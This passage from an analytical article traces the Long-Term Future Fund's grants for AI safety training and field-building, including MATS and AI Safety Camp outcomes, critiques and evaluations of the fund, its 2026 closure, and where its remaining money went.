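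There is slightly more evidence about a two-day workshop in Japan, for which the fund gave $72,827 in February 2023. Conjecture, an AI safety company, planned to bring together about 20 alignment researchers from Britain and the United States and about 20 Japanese AI researchers, many of them senior. Parikh knew of very little outreach to strong research communities in Asia and liked the idea. Conjecture later told the fund that some of the Japanese participants were thinking of starting an alignment organisation.

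Parikh's doubts were about Conjecture. A company with unrestricted money has a reason to ask funders for its most attractive project, which it might have paid for anyway, and then spend its own money on something less useful. The grant might also give Conjecture more influence than Parikh was comfortable with. For these reasons, Parikh treated the grant as about a quarter as cost-effective as it would otherwise have been. Few of the fund's other write-ups include a figure for this kind of discount.

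The managers also disagreed about a $99,330 grant to Alignment Ecosystem Development, which maintained about 15 websites and other projects for people new to AI safety. Habryka wasn't especially keen on any one project, but he had heard from many people the organisation had helped. Two managers who examined the application closely were unconvinced that it met the bar for funding. Some worried that the organisation was doing too many things at once, and that newcomers would think less of the field if they were introduced to it through mediocre work. The grant was approved by a vote.

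### AI Safety Camp loses its funder

In December 2022 the fund gave AI Safety Camp $72,500 for participants' stipends at its 2023 virtual edition. This was the fund's fifth grant to the camp and brought the total to $252,500. As with MATS, the fund also supported some participants directly. Jacques Thibodeau received $22,000 to spend three more months on a camp project to build a dataset and a tool for alignment researchers. Guillaume Corlouer received $6,800 for research at the camp on whether language models can learn to search through possible solutions.

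Zhang and colleagues listed no further grant to the camp itself among the awards up to April 2024. In January 2024 its organisers announced that they were running the ninth edition without funding and that it might be the last.

They had also commissioned an impact assessment from Arb Research, a consultancy. Arb surveyed past participants and looked at what they had gone on to do. It estimated that 5 to 10% had become AI safety researchers who would not otherwise have joined the field, and that each of these had cost the camp roughly $12,000 to $30,000. At MacDermott's rate, the same money would pay for one and a half to four months of an extension stipend.

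This cost per researcher is much more useful than the number of papers or alumni because it is meant to exclude people who would have entered the field anyway. That adjustment is its weakest part, since it relies heavily on participants' guesses. If half of the researchers Arb credited to the camp would have joined regardless, the cost for each of the others doubles to between $24,000 and $60,000. The figure also covers only the camp's spending, so it understates the cost of bringing in someone like Thibodeau, who needed another grant to continue.

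## 2024 to 2026: evidence of results, new funders and the fund's closure

By the time MATS invited applications for summer 2026, 446 fellows had been through the programme. About 80% of its alumni were working directly on AI safety or security, and around 10% had co-founded a start-up in the field. In an earlier call for applicants, MATS gave the same 80% figure, but only for people who had finished before 2025. It also counted more than 200 alumni at employers including the AI companies Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, the UK AI Security Institute, the think tank RAND, and research organisations such as Redwood Research and METR.

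### How much the alumni figures show

MATS published these numbers to attract applicants. Its alumni surveys give a better idea of how reliable they are. *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis* (utilistrutil, 2024) reports that 72 people, or 46% of the alumni of the first four programmes, answered a survey in 2024. Those programmes ended in summer 2023, so they produced many of the scholars whose extensions the fund paid for. Of the respondents, 78% were doing alignment work, in a job or internship or independently.

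The response rate implies about 157 alumni. The true share doing alignment work was between 36%, if none of the 85 who didn't reply were doing it, and 90%, if all of them were. Neither extreme is likely, but people who have left a field have less reason to answer a survey about it. MATS also listed three alumni working on AI capabilities, including one on the Anthropic team that does the first stage of model training.

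A survey of MATS alumni in the third quarter of 2025 received 123 replies. MATS (2026) warned that respondents were heavily skewed towards engaged and successful alumni, and treated the results as an upper bound on the programme's effect. The employer figures are hard to use because, in most cohorts, the same large majority appears both at AI safety organisations and at leading AI companies. Respondents most often credited MATS with improving their research or technical skills (32 people), strengthening their résumé (30) and providing professional connections (24).

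The same survey covered funding after MATS, which is closer to what the LTFF provided. Of the 106 respondents in the breakdown by cohort, about 49 had received such funding. The share fell from 18 of 20 in the fourth and fifth cohorts to 7 of 33 in the eighth, though the eighth had much less time to apply. These figures do not separate the LTFF's money from other funders'.

MATS also followed up with the 36 scholars who took part in the spring 2024 extension. Within about five months, 61% were working full-time on AI safety and another 22% were doing some safety-related work. Three-quarters had published something, though blog posts and code counted. A third were doing independent research, and many of them probably needed another grant to continue.

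None of this isolates the effect of an LTFF stipend. About 2,200 people applied to MATS for summer 2026, and about 120, or one in 18, received offers. Scholars who wanted an LTFF stipend then also had to persuade the fund's managers. People who pass both selections have good prospects with or without the stipend.

The fund could have made a fairer comparison between applicants who scored just above its cut-off and those who scored just below it, since the two groups were probably similar except for the money. The cut-off also moved, so similar applicants got different answers depending on when they applied. If the funded applicants had entered the field much more often, the grants were probably the reason. Nobody seems to have made this comparison.

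The clearest individual case is Marius Hobbhahn, who began research on AI safety in 2022 with an LTFF grant while doing a doctorate. He then joined MATS and founded Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for signs of deception. In *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, Bergal (2026) quotes Hobbhahn calling personal grants "super important". They settled his worries about money and a stable career, and he was encouraged that somebody was willing to back him. But he thought Apollo could not have existed without MATS. Bergal, who chaired the LTFF until 2023, acknowledges that the interviews were cherry-picked from people now doing valuable work.

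### Outside scrutiny

Sempere's review had covered only the fund's early rounds. Giving What We Can, an organisation that advises donors, recommended the LTFF as a top-rated fund in *Our 2023 evaluations of evaluators* (2023) and promised it half the budget of its own new fund for reducing catastrophic risks. Its four main reasons were that the LTFF had high-quality applicants, a good basic process for choosing among them and room to use more money, and that donors had no clearly better alternative in this area.

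None of these reasons concerns what grantees later achieved. The evaluators were looking for the best available option for someone who already wanted to reduce catastrophic risks, and a fund can be that without having shown good results. They also wanted the managers to record better reasons for their grants and answer applicants faster, and attributed both problems to the growth in applications.

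The evaluation was fairly brief, with evaluators spending about ten researcher-days on average on each organisation in that year's project, including planning and correspondence. They acknowledged several conflicts of interest, limited access to relevant information and a lack of expertise in the field. They belonged to the same charitable group as EA Funds at the time. The LTFF had not kept its records with such an evaluation in mind.

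In 2024 a critic on the Effective Altruism Forum searched the fund's older grants for results. The main example was a July 2022 grant of $100,000 to a company planning a video game about the difficulty of building AI that lets people switch it off. Almost two years later, the critic could find no sign of the game. The critic also complained about people who had received large sums to change careers and independent researchers who had published nothing, and called for a thorough review of past grants.

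The manager who had assessed the game agreed that the grant looked bad in retrospect, but argued that most new ventures produce nothing and that money had been unusually plentiful at the time. With more time, the manager would have made better public reviews of past grants one of their top priorities. The fund required a progress report every six months and could reclaim money that grantees had spent on anything other than the grant's purpose. It was reluctant to reclaim money over poor results unless it and the grantee had agreed beforehand what good results would be, and agreeing on this could double the time an application took.

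This is a reasonable defence of the individual grant, but it doesn't address the complaint that donors couldn't tell how often risky grants succeeded. One commenter suggested spending about 2% of the money on an outside evaluator. Two percent of the $13.0 million that the fund recommended in grants between January 2022 and April 2023 would have been $260,000, or about seven average grants.

### Larger funders take over the work

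By then the LTFF was supplying a small part of the money for training. Bergal works on the Coefficient Giving team that tries to bring more people into work on catastrophic risks, mostly from AI. That team gave away more than $150 million in 2025, over four times what the LTFF gave in its whole existence. Its largest grantees included:

- MATS
- BlueDot Impact, which runs online courses
- Constellation, a research centre in Berkeley
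- the careers organisation 80,000 Hours
- many university groups

Other organisations had taken over some of the fund's smaller jobs. MATS fellows can now apply for a funded extension of six to twelve months, which covers much of the gap that the LTFF's stipends used to fill. Kairos gives university groups advice and money.

However, bigger funders do not necessarily replace small grants. Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI* offered around $10 million in 2026 for work in countries other than the United States and China, including field-building. Most grants were to be between $100,000 and $2 million, whereas some of the LTFF's local organisers had received little more than $10,000.

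### Why the managers stopped

EA Funds announced the fund's closure on 11 August 2026. Parikh gave his reasons in the Long-Term Future Fund's *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*, and said that other managers might not agree with all of them. When the fund started in 2017, few others made grants in AI safety, but by 2026 several organisations were making many grants for technical research, policy, career changes and field-building.

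The managers also had other work that seemed more valuable to them. Parikh thought it mattered more to the field that people notice important ideas others had overlooked, and act on them quickly, than that they spend more hours reading applications, even with a great deal of new money on the way. In his view, full-time grantmakers have too little contact with research or with running an organisation to be good at this.

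Parikh's last reason was legal and administrative. Most of the fund's grants fitted comfortably within what CEA could do, but many of his favourites did not, including grants to individuals, to companies and to work close to politics. These took a disproportionate amount of time and created legal or reputational risks for CEA. Parikh noticed that he was adjusting what he would consider to suit CEA. He thought CEA's caution was reasonable but did not want to keep working within it. Stipends and career-transition grants went to individuals, so these constraints probably affected the fund's training work more than its support for established charities.

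Closing the LTFF might do little harm because other funders have arrived. According to Parikh, nobody else took over the fund because its record mostly reflected the judgment of particular people, so a new team working under the old name would have inherited a reputation it had not earned.

### Where the last $3.7 million went

The managers kept control of $2.8 million, about three-quarters of the remaining money, for existing applicants and other projects of the kind the fund had always supported. That would pay for about 74 grants at the fund's average payment in 2023 and early 2024. The other $0.9 million or so went to the Transformative AI Fund (TAIF), which EA Funds opened in the LTFF's place.

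Most of the managers' share was to go through Lightcone Commons, a platform where donors share applications and advice. It belongs to Lightcone Infrastructure, which Habryka runs. In *Lightcone Commons*, Habryka (2026) expected the first round to distribute $15 million to $25 million, with about $2 million from the LTFF. That would leave roughly $0.8 million for the managers to grant directly.

Donors on the platform rank the projects they want to support, or the evaluators whose judgment they want to follow. When two donors choose the same project, they split the cost in proportion to their budgets. If the LTFF brought $2 million and another donor brought $6 million, and both wanted a project to receive $100,000, the LTFF would pay $25,000 and the other donor $75,000. The fund could therefore use its last dollars to help start more projects than it could have paid for alone, provided other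 donors chose the same ones.

Habryka was both a manager of the fund sending the money and the head of the organisation receiving it. Lightcone waived its usual 5% fee, which would have been about $100,000 on $2 million. A reader pointed out that the waiver dealt with only part of the problem. In such a small field, the people choosing projects will often be friends or former colleagues of those running them, and that can affect where the money goes. Lightcone Commons has since decided its first round of grants.

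Donors now have less outside advice to rely on. In *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund* (2026), Giving What We Can explained that its assessment of the LTFF could not carry over to a fund with a new team and a different scope. The other fund it had recommended in this area was also closing. Giving What We Can approached eight possible replacements, but only one, which works on nuclear weapons policy, was ready for an evaluation in 2026.

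TAIF's turn is likely to come in early 2027. In the meantime, Giving What We Can's *Transformative AI Fund* said the LTFF's managers had sent a positive signal by giving up roughly $1 million that they themselves could have granted. The signal is fairly weak, because both funds belonged to EA Funds and Parikh was staying on as an adviser to the new one. EA Funds promised TAIF's first quarterly report before the end of 2026 and asked people to judge the fund by its quarterly reports rather than its launch announcement.

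### Are people or organisations scarce?

TAIF has a full-time team, led by Lowe Lundin, and a different view of what the field lacks. EA Funds argues that there are plenty of courses, fellowships and grants for developing people, but much less help for anyone starting an organisation that could employ them. Founders usually face months of uncertain fundraising when they could take a safe job instead, and EA Funds thinks more people would try if small grants were easier to get. TAIF expects most of the attempts it backs to achieve little, and a few to achieve enough to justify funding them all.

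EA Funds cites an estimate by Nan Ransohoff that new wealth from AI could add $37 billion to $100 billion a year to what donors intend to give, with much of the early spending aimed at making the arrival of advanced AI go well. If so, the field will need organisations that can use the money, and building them is urgent because it takes time.

EA Funds' Transformative AI Fund (TAIF) still lists training for researchers and practitioners among the things it supports, usually with grants of $10,000 to $150,000. Nearly all of the MATS extension stipends would have fallen within that range.

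Bergal argues for putting more effort into developing people. If someone spends a short time persuading an equally able friend to work on AI safety for life, the friend's career nearly doubles what the first person would have achieved alone. This assumes that the friend is as able and would not have joined anyway.

Bergal cites a 2023 Coefficient Giving survey as evidence that career choices can be influenced. The survey covered 329 people who were working on catastrophic risks or seemed likely to. Of these, 60% listed a programme or organisation that Bergal's team was funding among the four biggest influences on their careers. A quarter named a university group and a fifth named 80,000 Hours. Only six people, or 2%, named MATS, and the LTFF was not among the common answers.

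The low figures for MATS and the LTFF are partly due to timing, because the survey mostly captured influences from 2020 to 2022. People may also remember the group they joined better than the fund that paid for it. The 60% figure is probably too high, because Coefficient Giving ran the survey itself and found some respondents through organisations that recruit people into the field, as Bergal acknowledges.

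Julian Hazell, a grantmaker on Coefficient Giving's AI governance and policy team, is also keen on this work. He told Bergal that, if he could, he would move a decent number of people from research and policy into training others. His own career began with a grant and a fellowship, which he said made him useful much faster, though he thought he would probably have entered AI governance eventually without them. If his case is typical, a training grant often adds a few years of someone's work to the field rather than a whole career.

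The two positions overlap. Bergal also calls for founders, and thinks that many of the people the big safety organisations are now hiring would do more good by starting or joining a training organisation. 80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding* likewise reports that some of the most promising roles in this work are hard to fill.

The main disagreement is about whether the next person who finishes a course can find work in the field. In 2020 Gleave expected that organisations would soon need more newcomers than were available. EA Funds' account suggests that the opposite has happened. The MATS figures fit either view. Most alumni who answered the surveys had found work in the field, but MATS accepts so few applicants that its graduates' results are little guide to everyone else's chances. Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, told Bergal it was very unclear whether a research organisation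 like his or a training programme like MATS would do more to increase safety research. He thought MATS looked "at the very least competitive".

One commenter on Bergal's post favored spending less on beginners, guessing that half of the people who start studying AI safety in the next year will never catch up with AI systems at research. Another commenter replied that most of the field's value comes from other work, such as helping people understand the risks. Bergal answered that many newcomers, including some university students, do useful work within a year.

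A lack of money may not be what keeps experienced people out, either. *A proposed strategy to attract competent, experienced talent* argues that a career-transition grant pays for a move someone has already decided to make, and that "something else has to spark it". It proposes seeking out able mid-career people and helping them become founders, which would serve both sides of the argument.

The expected money could also fail to arrive. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, asks how likely it is that the leading AI companies will lose 80% of their value or revenue within two years. One commenter on a draft reported an AI system's estimate of 10% and would have guessed higher. Several of the field's main donors hold much of their wealth in AI, so their giving could shrink at the same time. A crash would hurt new organisations most, as they have salaries to pay every month.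 People who had already trained would keep their skills but have fewer places to use them.
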